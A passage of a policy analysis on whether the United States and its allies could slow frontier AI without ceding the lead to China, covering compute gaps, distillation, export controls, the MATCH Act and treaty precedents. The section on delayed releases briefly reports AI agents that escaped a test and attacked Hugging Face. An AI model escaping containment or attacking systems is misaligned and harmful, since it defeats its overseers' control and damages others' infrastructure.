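| Parrack | National compute | 9 | 16 months |
| Institute for Progress | Top laboratories, including rented chips | 16 | 21 months |
| Lin Junyang | Laboratories | 10 to 100 | 17 to 34 months |

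For a race to train the best model, comparing companies is more relevant than comparing national totals, but the company comparisons disagree the most, and much depends on which Chinese company is chosen. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance are much richer than MiniMax or Zhipu.

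The calculation also leaves out better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, and both countries benefit equally, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. A ninefold advantage then gives a lead of only 10 months, and halving one's compute shortens it by 3 months instead of 5. Because the lead and the loss from each halving shrink in the same proportion, American companies with a ninefold advantage could halve their compute three times and stay barely ahead, whatever the growth rate.

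### What Chinese laboratories gain by following closely

The Institute for Progress calculates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. Chinese models are only about half that far behind. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, which it thinks saves China about 6.5 months.

ChinaTalk prefers a broader term, "drafting", from the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. Chinese companies also copy methods that American ones have already shown to work, and hear about others from blog posts, gossip or spies. They can also save money by waiting. American laboratories pay high prices for new training data and for practice environments in which models learn by trial and error, and the sellers often charge much less for them a few months later. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind now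 and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely.

Inventing better algorithms probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute, according to Epoch AI, because a company with more chips can test more ideas and pay more for talent. Copying algorithms helps, but American companies copy Chinese methods too. Even if a follower understands a breakthrough at once, it needs perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader keeps advancing during that time.

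Distillation helps the follower more than the leader, and it needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from conversations with Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. A distilled model loses ability if it is much smaller than the model it learns from, and it still needs a lot of its own trial-and-error training.

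The Institute for Progress's figure is consistent with this estimate, because a follower would have to use its compute four times as efficiently to recover half the months it loses to a 16-fold compute gap. But both estimates rely on the same experiments with DeepSeek-R1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and block users who seem to be harvesting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

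Coding ability will be particularly hard to protect. A developer who uses Claude to write software can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, even if its reasoning is hidden. A rival can train on those actions and check the results by running the code. Alibaba's distillation campaign, which involved 151 million exchanges with Claude, concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. According to ChinaTalk, coding is where China has gained most by following and is closest to the United States. Coding is also the ability that matters most for recursive self-improvement, because most AI research is software work.

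If China depends this heavily on following, an American pause would slow it down too. Chinese laboratories could keep learning from models already released and would match them in six or seven months. Passing them would be harder because there would be nobody ahead to follow. Relying on its own compute, China would need 13 or 14 months from the start of the pause just to reach the same level. mtslive likewise argues that laboratories able to keep up with American models would not necessarily take the lead if those models stopped improving.

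### Limits on inputs and delayed releases

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing American AI. A government could limit what companies put into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate it. Or it could let them build at full speed but make them test finished models for longer before releasing them.

ChinaTalk expects limits on inputs to use up part of the American lead but not all of it, because each further step in ability takes several times more compute than the one before. The Institute for Progress's figures equate a 16-fold compute advantage with a 13-month lead, so each halving of American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. The measured lead might shrink by even less. If Chinese labs always recover half of the gap by following American ones, cutting American compute by half would reduce the measured lead from 6.5 months to about 5, and cutting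 it by three quarters would leave just over 3.

The limits could apply to only some research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting a threshold at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. If companies crossed it, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. That could give safety researchers more compute as well as more time. But someone would have to decide which research is risky, and companies would have good reason to dispute those decisions.

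Suppose American companies each wait an extra six months before releasing a model. Chinese companies would then learn from those models six months later. If learning from American models speeds them up by about six months, the real gap between American and Chinese companies may stay the same or even widen.

But the public would not see the real gap. It would see American products arriving six months later and Chinese ones close behind or level with them, which would create pressure to end the delay. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Models that only their developer can use are unlikely to reassure a politician who thinks this way.

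Delayed releases also do not address the main danger in Amodei's essay. A company could use the unreleased model to build the next one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test, so a longer wait before release would not have stopped them. Delays help against misuse by customers, and could be combined with limits on inputs, which slow development inside the company.

### How China could still overtake

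The estimates so far assume that algorithms improve at a moderate rate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that the compute needed to match an existing model falls much faster than they assume. The paper combines estimates of training compute with test scores to work out how quickly the compute needed for each score fell. One way of averaging the results gave a 60-fold fall each year and another gave 16-fold. The author expects about 20-fold over the next year.

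At that rate, if American companies paused and Chinese compute grew fivefold a year, China would close a ninefold gap in under six months. If chip controls stopped Chinese compute from growing, it would take nine months. But the true rate is very uncertain. One reader who replied to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought 60-fold was too high and threefold too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the usual assumptions could shift estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also finds that many of the gains may come from a few methods that work best at large scale, which would favour the country with more chips. China also might not move ahead as fast as it catches up, since part of the saving comes from knowing that something works.

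**Stolen weights.** A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished model without training it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal weights, and cites RAND research that found frontier companies were not on track to protect themselves against a state. China would still have far fewer chips to run the stolen model on. But theft during a pause would be especially damaging, because the Americans would have no newer model on the way and China could start improving the stolen one immediately. Parrack hopes that companies would use a slower pace to strengthen their security, but some may not do so unless the law requires it.

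**One national project.** Parrack also raises the possibility that China would pool its compute while the United States could not. By Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to one, a merger of four equal Chinese companies would have more compute than the leading American company. According to Epoch AI's figures, all Chinese companies together had at least 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI probably averaged no more than about 1.3 million each.

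Pooling compute in a state project would require major sacrifices from China. Its companies would have to take chips away from hundreds of millions of users and make Nvidia and Huawei hardware work together, and they could not easily transfer rented chips. It is also unclear whether Beijing wants to do this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of staying a year or two behind in models while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons faster. Still, a long American pause might change Beijing's mind by putting first place within reach. America's best response would be to pool compute too, since about a ninth of its stock would match everything China has. It could do that through Belfield's joint project, but not if its companies were competing under separate limits.

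Parrack also considers the objection that export controls could fail. If China bought enough chips to cut the American advantage from 9:1 to 3:1, the lead in the worked example would fall from 16 months to 8. A slowdown that was safe when it began could then become too long halfway through, so the coalition would need to be able to shorten it.

Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to narrow the gap much for two or three years, but is much less sure about what happens after that. Chinese chips may become plentiful around 2029 or 2030. The United States therefore could not sustain a pause of decades, like the one the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes, on its own.

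China's advantages in talent, electricity and data worry many Americans too, but Qian doubts they could change the outcome during a slowdown. Electricity cannot replace missing chips, and Chinese and American companies train their models largely on the same internet. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025.

If China did move ahead, the United States could then follow. Furman expects the two countries to keep learning from each other and does not think the race has a finish line. That would make a mistake easier to recover from, provided that American companies had kept their larger stock of chips. But it would help little if the first country to automate AI research pulled ahead too fast for anyone to follow.

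### How long a slowdown could last

A coalition with a seven-month lead could pause completely for seven months before China caught up. It could instead work at half speed for 14 months, because the gap would then close by only half a month each month. The table shows this calculation for the main sets of assumptions, with China continuing at its present rate.

| Assumptions | Complete pause | Half speed |
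|---|---|---|
| Ninefold compute; matching an existing model gets 20 times cheaper each year | 6 months | 11 months |
| Lead measured by public releases | 7 months | 14 months |
| The same, plus two months for unreleased models | 9 months | 18 months |
| Ninefold compute; algorithms improve threefold a year | 10 months | 19 months |
| China cannot follow American models | 13 to 14 months | 26 to 28 months |
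| Ninefold compute; no better algorithms | 16 months | 33 months |

Stolen weights or a single Chinese project could shorten any of these considerably.

Amodei's extra year of safety research would use up 12 months of the lead. Only the last two rows allow a delay that long, and none allows two years. The last row is the least realistic because it assumes that algorithms don't improve. A year of delay therefore requires the United States to stop most distillation and copying, or to increase its advantage in compute first.

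Better enforcement of chip controls could do some of that. The Institute for Progress estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its compute from rented chips and another fifth from smuggled ones, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Cutting off both would leave China with a little over half of its current compute. That would add about three months to the American lead if algorithms improve threefold a year, or four to five months if they do not improve. Added to a nine-month lead, this would make a year's delay just possible.

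The new controls will take time to have their full effect. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, although Tencent already expects delays in training its models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are in a weaker position because they make no profit and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. These three also produce many of the models that researchers use to measure the gap, so the measured gap may grow before China's largest companies have slowed down much.

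## Whether the United States and its allies would act together

Cutting off smuggled and rented chips would lengthen the American lead, but China could recover some of the loss by making more chips with Dutch and Japanese tools. Members of a coalition therefore need to withhold the same goods, and each also needs to limit its own AI developers. Washington can press its allies hard over exports because their products contain American technology, but no ally has a comparable way to make Washington restrain American companies.

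### What the allies withhold from China

The table shows what the four main chip-supplying allies restrict and what business they have in China.

| Ally | Main products | Main restrictions on China | Business at stake in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | No EUV machines since 2019; licences for the best immersion DUV machines since 2023 | 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 |
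| Japan | Etching, deposition and coating tools; Nikon's immersion machines | Licences for 23 types of tool since 2023 | A larger share of Tokyo Electron's revenue than of ASML's |
| South Korea | More than four fifths of high-bandwidth memory | Blocks on some technology transfers; an American rule covers the memory | Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China |
| Taiwan | TSMC's chips and packaging | Limits on helping China's chip industry; Huawei and SMIC on a restricted list since June 2025 | About a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2024 |

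The figures for ASML and Tokyo Electron come from Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, and TSMC's from its own results.

All four governments can put goods on a national control list. The Netherlands and Japan did so in 2023 under existing laws, Japan's dating from 1949. Both have much less power to restrict particular buyers. CSIS found in early 2025 that EU countries had no list of restricted buyers and would have to use sanctions instead. Japan's list of restricted buyers covered only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

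No ally has a real equivalent of America's foreign direct product rule, and companies can escape controls that apply only to exports from their home country. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms moved production of the chemicals to their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal but defeated the purpose of the controls. A toolmaker could do the same by opening a factory in a country without controls.

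The largest gap is in servicing machines that China already has. American law stops Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing tools in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

Weak laws are only part of the reason the allies have done less than Washington. The Dutch and Japanese governments found the authority they needed once they decided to act, but they acted slowly. Both announced their planned controls in March 2023, but Japan's did not begin until July and the Dutch ones until September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment that June and July, most of it from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

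*Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) reports that some Japanese officials and executives worried in 2023 that following Washington on export controls would provoke Beijing and hurt companies with many Chinese customers. A ban is also harder to accept when a foreign rival can take the lost business. The Netherlands loses revenue by withholding EUV machines, but no other country can sell them to China instead. American and Japanese companies compete in etching equipment, so a ban by one country would send Chinese customers to the other.

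### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon set the allies a deadline. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would end sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It would also require officials to presume against granting licences for tools, spare parts or technical support to any factory of Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT or the memory maker YMTC, including those of subsidiaries founded later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

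Suppose the bill became law on 20 December 2026 with the deadlines in the Senate's version. American officials would have 60 days, until mid-February, to list the machines and factories it covers. The allies would have 150 days, until mid-May, to adopt equivalent controls. If the Netherlands did not, the Commerce Department would apply the foreign direct product rule, and ASML would need an American licence to ship a machine from its Dutch factory to Shanghai. A national security waiver could postpone this requirement once, by up to 90 days, to mid-August. The House version allows 240 days from the start, also until mid-August, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article by Amuse on X that opposes the bill.

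Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that leaders of both chambers and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Congress has not yet passed it, and the White House could still ask for changes, but a defence bill has passed every year for half a century. Two companion measures would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and require a way to track exported AI chips.

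The agreed text would require ASML to get American permission to maintain restricted machines in China, whereas the original banned such work outright. The servicing rule may matter more than the ban on sales. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), but without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. If Washington grants permission freely, the act will have little effect on China before about 2030.

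The Dutch government calls the MATCH Act's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable" and prefers to decide on licences case by case. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own interest because two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, supply ASML. Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". According to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026), the Dutch parliament has written to Congress to warn that the restrictions could undermine the technological advantage they are meant to protect.

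Hindustan Times also argues that the act would backfire. One broker estimates that Chinese companies' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter. A ban would give them more customers. If ASML had to stop servicing its machines, Shanghai Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. The ban would also affect goods that have little to do with AI. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines.

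China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two thirds of ASML's exports of them. Nick Brown, a researcher interviewed in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, argues that if imports continue at this rate, China could match or nearly match the United States in making AI chips within a decade. Banning the sale of these machines to China would probably speed up Chinese toolmaking, as earlier controls seem to have done. But China makes so few of them itself that a ban would probably preserve more of the American lead in the early 2030s than it would lose later.

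Earlier cases suggest that the Dutch would comply. During Trump's first term, ASML was about to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and American law did not cover it. American officials showed the Dutch prime minister an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch let the export licence lapse. In 2024 the Dutch extended their own licensing to two older immersion machines that Washington had already begun to license. Amuse on X uses these cases to argue that presidents can get results without a deadline. The cases also show how much of the allies' cooperation has depended on the threat of American rules.

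CNAS, which supports the act, accepts that it would anger allies but thinks one more firm action is "unlikely to be the breaking point". That is a guess, and CNAS itself says American tariffs and policy reversals have already tried the allies' patience. The allies resent being asked to give up Chinese revenue while Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China. The companion ban on Blackwell sales partly answers that complaint, but Nvidia could still sell older chips there.

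Washington could also offer compensation. Park argues that it should acknowledge and offset the uneven costs of its controls. ASML's finance chief has said that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14% to 15%. Based on ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that would be less than €5 billion a year, which is less than Nvidia now takes in each week. That is a small sum for a coalition that considers the controls vital to its security, but the debate over the act has not included any provision for compensation.

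### Pax Silica

The Trump administration already has a coalition for the AI supply chain, called Pax Silica. Ng's *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (2025) reports that Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed its founding declaration in December 2025. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also lists the Netherlands as a member. The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Taiwan, which makes the chips, takes part only as a guest.

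The declaration does not commit anyone to export controls. Its text, reproduced in the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), covers investment, minerals, data centres and fair competition. The closest it comes to controls is a line about cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies. A government whose policy is to license DUV machines for China can sign that without changing its policy. Singapore's digital ministry calls the declaration non-binding (MDDI, 2025), and the Elcano Royal Institute concludes that it introduces no new semiconductor policies.

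Ten members went somewhat further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. It calls protecting sensitive technologies a shared endeavour and sets up working groups, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* says the declaration commits the signatories to stronger safeguards against the theft or illicit transfer of AI technologies that could give an adversary a military or intelligence advantage. These safeguards could help against smuggling, particularly since Singapore signed. But the declaration does not restrict legal sales, and neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed it.

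Washington has also tried to enforce loyalty through warnings. A leaked State Department letter told 35 partner governments that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*. Yet within days of signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical cooperation on AI with Chinese leaders, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. A coalition that hoped to bring China into an agreement might welcome Australia's dialogue. It would worry more about the complaint of "discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington" from Pablo Chavez, a CNAS fellow quoted in Cytera's *Pax Silica*.

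### China's hold on minerals

China can retaliate by withholding minerals that chipmakers, carmakers and arms manufacturers need. It mines 69% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and precision machinery, and refines almost 90%, according to the Elcano Royal Institute. Refining is often the main bottleneck for other minerals too. The Standard, citing the International Energy Agency, says China is the largest refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals.

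China used this power in October 2025. On 29 September the United States had extended its trade restrictions on blacklisted Chinese firms to companies at least half owned by them, a change known as the affiliates rule. Ten days later China added five rare earths to the seven that already needed an export licence. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods made with American technology. China would review requests to use the metals in making advanced chips case by case.

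Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October he and Xi agreed to a truce in which China suspended the new measures and the United States suspended the affiliates rule, each for a year. China kept its earlier licensing of seven rare earths, and Washington kept its main controls on chips and tools. Business Today reported that by November 2026 American officials were accusing Beijing of breaking the truce and were pressing it to send more rare earths to the United States and to allies such as Japan.

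The episode showed that Beijing could make Washington withdraw an export control within weeks. A factory can run out of magnets in months, whereas a ban on chipmaking tools takes years to have its full effect, so the coalition would face shortages long before it saw much benefit from the ban. Elcano expects the allies to depend on China for some minerals for at least another decade, which is about as long as China is likely to depend on foreign lithography machines.

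The truce does not prove that every new control would bring a similar response. Washington tightened its rules on rented chips on 16 November 2026, and Xi still welcomed Trump three days later. *The Lithography Lever* also suggests that a gradual, long-term limit on DUV machines might provoke China less than a sudden measure like the affiliates rule. But a gradual limit lets China stockpile, as it did in 2023, and the MATCH Act's eight months would give it time to do so again.

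Retaliation could also divide the allies. Beijing could cut off supplies to Dutch or Japanese factories but not American ones. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned years ago that Dutch alignment with Washington "will not be without consequences". To hold together, the coalition would probably need shared mineral reserves and a promise to help whichever member China punished. Pax Silica's members have discussed diversifying supplies but have not promised to help one another if China retaliates.

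### COCOM, the Cold War precedent

From 1950 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, kept weapons and advanced industrial goods from the Soviet bloc and, for much of that time, China. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and eventually Australia. They had no treaty, but they agreed unanimously on which goods to control, and each government enforced the lists under its own law.

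COCOM held together mainly because its members feared the Soviet army. American aid helped in the early years, when Western Europe was rebuilding and Congress threatened to cut aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. The unanimity rule also helped, by keeping the lists of embargoed goods close to what the allies were willing to enforce.

COCOM's members were less willing to comply whenever Washington asked for stricter controls than they thought necessary. In the 1950s the controls on China were stricter than those on the Soviet Union. Britain wanted the trade and dropped the extra controls in 1957, and most other members soon did the same. In 1982 Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan gave up after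 about five months.

Cheating was a separate problem. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools and control equipment that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. The United States discovered the sale years later, when the Soviet Union already had the machines.

COCOM survived these disputes, but its members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. They later replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser body poorly suited to controlling chips. CSIS notes that Wassenaar's rules forbid controls aimed at any one country and require every member's consent to add an item, and that Russia is a member. Adding an item can take up to three years, by which time Nvidia may have released another generation of chips.

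The pipeline dispute is the closest precedent for the MATCH Act, since in both cases Washington claimed authority over European goods because they contained American technology. The Dutch would find it harder to defy Washington than Britain and France did. ASML needs American components to build its machines and American customers to buy them, and the Dutch government already accepts that China should not have the most advanced machines. But six EU governments have now objected together, and a formal European order to ignore the American rule would force ASML to violate one or the other.

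Lithography machines are easier to police than most goods on COCOM's lists, because they are huge and come from so few companies. The politics are harder, though, because China is a major customer for chipmaking tools and refines metals that the allies need, while the Soviet bloc bought little from COCOM's members and had far less to retaliate with. Many European governments also see China as less of a military threat than their predecessors saw in the Soviet Union. Judging by COCOM's history, a short list of controls on EUV and the best DUV machines is therefore more likely to last than a broad ban on older tools.

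COCOM's members denied the Soviet Union machines that they went on building and using freely. Members of a coalition for AI restraint would also have to give up something they want to build, so COCOM does not show whether allies would restrain themselves.

### Whether members would restrain their own developers

No state that controls part of the chip supply has adopted the restraint that Belfield, Amodei or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for. None caps the computing power used to train a model, makes developers wait between generations, or limits the use of AI to build better AI.

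The United States matters most because it has most of the frontier developers and most of the computing power. Trump has repeatedly rejected a slowdown. In late September 2026 he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and by November he would accept only "moderate" safety rules.

On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It resembles the first step in Amodei's plan, in which outsiders monitor the companies, but it doesn't slow them down.

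Some American states have passed binding laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law limits the size of the models these developers can train.

The EU's AI Act goes further. To offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe, developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a model off the market. This comes close to O'Keefe's plan, under which common standards would decide whether a developer could release a dangerous model. But European regulators cannot stop an American company from training a model in Texas and using it there to design the next one. In July 2026 the EU also postponed separate duties on high-risk uses of AI to the end of 2027 and later.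 South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to manage the models' risks but, like the EU's act, does not limit training.

The allies' agreements so far point away from restraint. At the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026, governments signed a statement in favour of a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can "test, deploy, and scale" AI (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*). The signatories included 35 countries and regions (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"*, 2026). One of the working groups planned in San Francisco will deal with "pro-innovation policy frameworks". These statements are not binding, so a later American government could reverse course without breaking a treaty, but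 they show that members currently expect the coalition to bring faster growth.

Restraint and export controls would burden different countries. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have few companies near the frontier, so a cap on training would have little direct effect on them, but export controls take revenue from some of their largest firms. For the United States, restraint would be the greater sacrifice. Washington could therefore offer to limit its own developers in return for tighter controls from the allies. CNAS argues that the United States must show it will bear costs if it wants real support from allies, although it is referring to tighter American chip controls and does not mention limits on developers. A cap on American training runs would be much stronger evidence of that willingness, and it would make it harder for the Dutch to dismiss the controls as a way of protecting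 American companies.

American politics can change quickly. According to Hindustan Times, bills to restrict chip sales had stalled in Congress for more than a year before a scandal won them support from both parties within weeks. A serious AI accident might do the same for restraint. The attack on Hugging Face in July tested this. By December it had led to a voluntary accord and several investigations, but no federal limit on what American companies may build.

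## Whether control of chips would bring outsiders into an agreement

A founding coalition that limited its own developers would still have to persuade other governments to accept the same limits. Its main inducement would be access to chips, which each government would weigh against what it had to give up. A simple inequality describes the choice:

join if A(1 − s) + R > G + D

- A is the value of access to the coalition's chips, cloud computing and models.
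- s is the share of that access the state can replace without joining, by making its own chips, smuggling them or buying from another supplier.
- R is the reduction in risk from joint restraint, counting only the part that depends on this state's decision.
- G is the gains the state forgoes by limiting its own developers, such as a chance of military superiority.
- D is the cost of depending on the coalition, which might cut off supplies in a later quarrel.

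Suppose, purely for illustration, that A = 10, R = 3, G = 7 and D = 2. A state that can replace a fifth of the access (s = 0.2) joins, because 8 + 3 = 11 is more than 7 + 2 = 9. If it can replace half, it refuses, because 5 + 3 = 8 is less than 9. The decision changes at s = 0.4.

Nobody has measured these quantities, and no cabinet would decide by adding them up. But the inequality shows that a ban on chips gives a state a reason to join only if joining ends the ban, because A is the difference between what members and non-members can get. If the coalition would refuse a state chips either way, A is zero however strict the ban is.

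### China's choice and everyone else's

China can already replace some of what the coalition controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and before the November restrictions Chinese companies were on course to rent roughly 3 million abroad in a year. If Chinese demand is roughly the sum of those two figures, China can meet a little over a fifth of it with chips made at home. Smuggling adds somewhat to what China can get without the coalition. Huawei could be making 3 million a year by 2029 or 2030, so an offer of chips will probably be worth much less to Beijing by then.

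Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives another reason chips may lose their value as leverage. Developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and design, which achieve the same result with less computing power. But better methods also make each additional chip more useful, so China might want foreign chips just as much as before.

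R could be large for China, because the United States would probably end its own slowdown if China refused to join. But Chinese officials do not all worry about the danger that Amodei emphasises. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) describes a September essay by Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security. Chen warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI to find software vulnerabilities on a large scale and carry out complex attacks on China's infrastructure. He was worried about American AI that does what its owners want. An agreement that only prevented AI from escaping human control would leave that threat in place, so one that also limited AI hacking would be worth more to him.

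A state such as Brazil, which has no advanced chip industry and no company near the frontier, has little to lose by limiting frontier training. But R is close to zero, because the world would be almost as safe if Brazil stayed out, and Brazil would benefit from everyone else's restraint anyway. Nearly all of its incentive to join would therefore have to come from chips and other rewards.

Smaller states also have good reason to worry about dependence. Chatham House calls Washington's chip export policy inconsistent and advises middle powers to be careful about trusting their security to AI systems they don't control. Sinha writes in The New Indian Express that every measure for slowing China in Amodei's essay would also slow India, which he ranks third in AI. An Indian government might therefore doubt that the coalition wanted India to succeed.

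The table applies the inequality to several cases. The numbers are again illustrative, and each row's scale applies only to that state.

| Case | A | s | R | G | D | A(1 − s) + R | G + D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, offered chips now | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 11 | 9 | Joins |
| China, offered chips after its own output grows | 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 9 | Refuses |
| China, offered no chips | 0 | – | 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 7 | Refuses |
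| Brazil, while only the coalition has chips to spare | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 5 | Joins |
| Brazil, once Huawei exports freely | 10 | 0.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | Refuses |

D is zero in the third row because China would not become more dependent on the coalition if the coalition sent it no chips.

The last two rows show that China's decision affects everyone else's. If China stays out and eventually has chips to export, Brazil can buy from Huawei and ignore the coalition's terms. Huawei cannot yet meet demand at home, so the coalition has some years to sign up smaller states. If China joined first, those states would have nowhere else to buy chips, which is a point in favour of the China-first plans.

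### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent. Its members agreed to phase out CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. They stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products that contained CFCs. A non-member could end these restrictions by proving that it met the protocol's limits.

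Analysts often credit the Montreal Protocol's trade limits with bringing in South Korea, which exported many of the affected goods. The limits were not enough to bring in China and India, which made their own CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, only after members created a fund in 1990 to help developing countries pay for the phase-out. Every state in the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol, and members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers.

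As in the chip plans, a few companies in a few countries dominated production of what the protocol restricted, and the restrictions on a state ended when it complied. China's case is particularly relevant because China could already make the restricted product. It joined when offered money and extra time, after a trade ban alone had failed to bring it in. O'Keefe's proposal to share AI's benefits is also meant to give outsiders a reason to join.

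But CFCs were fairly easy to give up, because chemical companies soon had substitutes. Tegmark thinks that controllable AI tools could likewise take the place of AGI, but few generals would agree. Cheating on CFCs is also easier to detect than a secret training run, which leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

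### Nordhaus's climate club

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" to deal with free riding, in which a country benefits from other countries' emission cuts without making its own. Members would keep their carbon price at or above an agreed level and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested the idea in a simulation with 15 regions. Without a tariff, the regions made hardly any emission cuts, because each did better by leaving the cuts to the others. With a tariff of a few percent, most regions joined at a carbon price of $25 a tonne. Getting every region to join was far harder at much higher carbon prices.

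Applied to AI, that last result implies that a mild obligation such as O'Keefe's safety tests would need only a modest reward, while a much more demanding ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would need a far larger one. If a coalition offered the same chips in return for either, it would probably attract many more members by requiring the tests.

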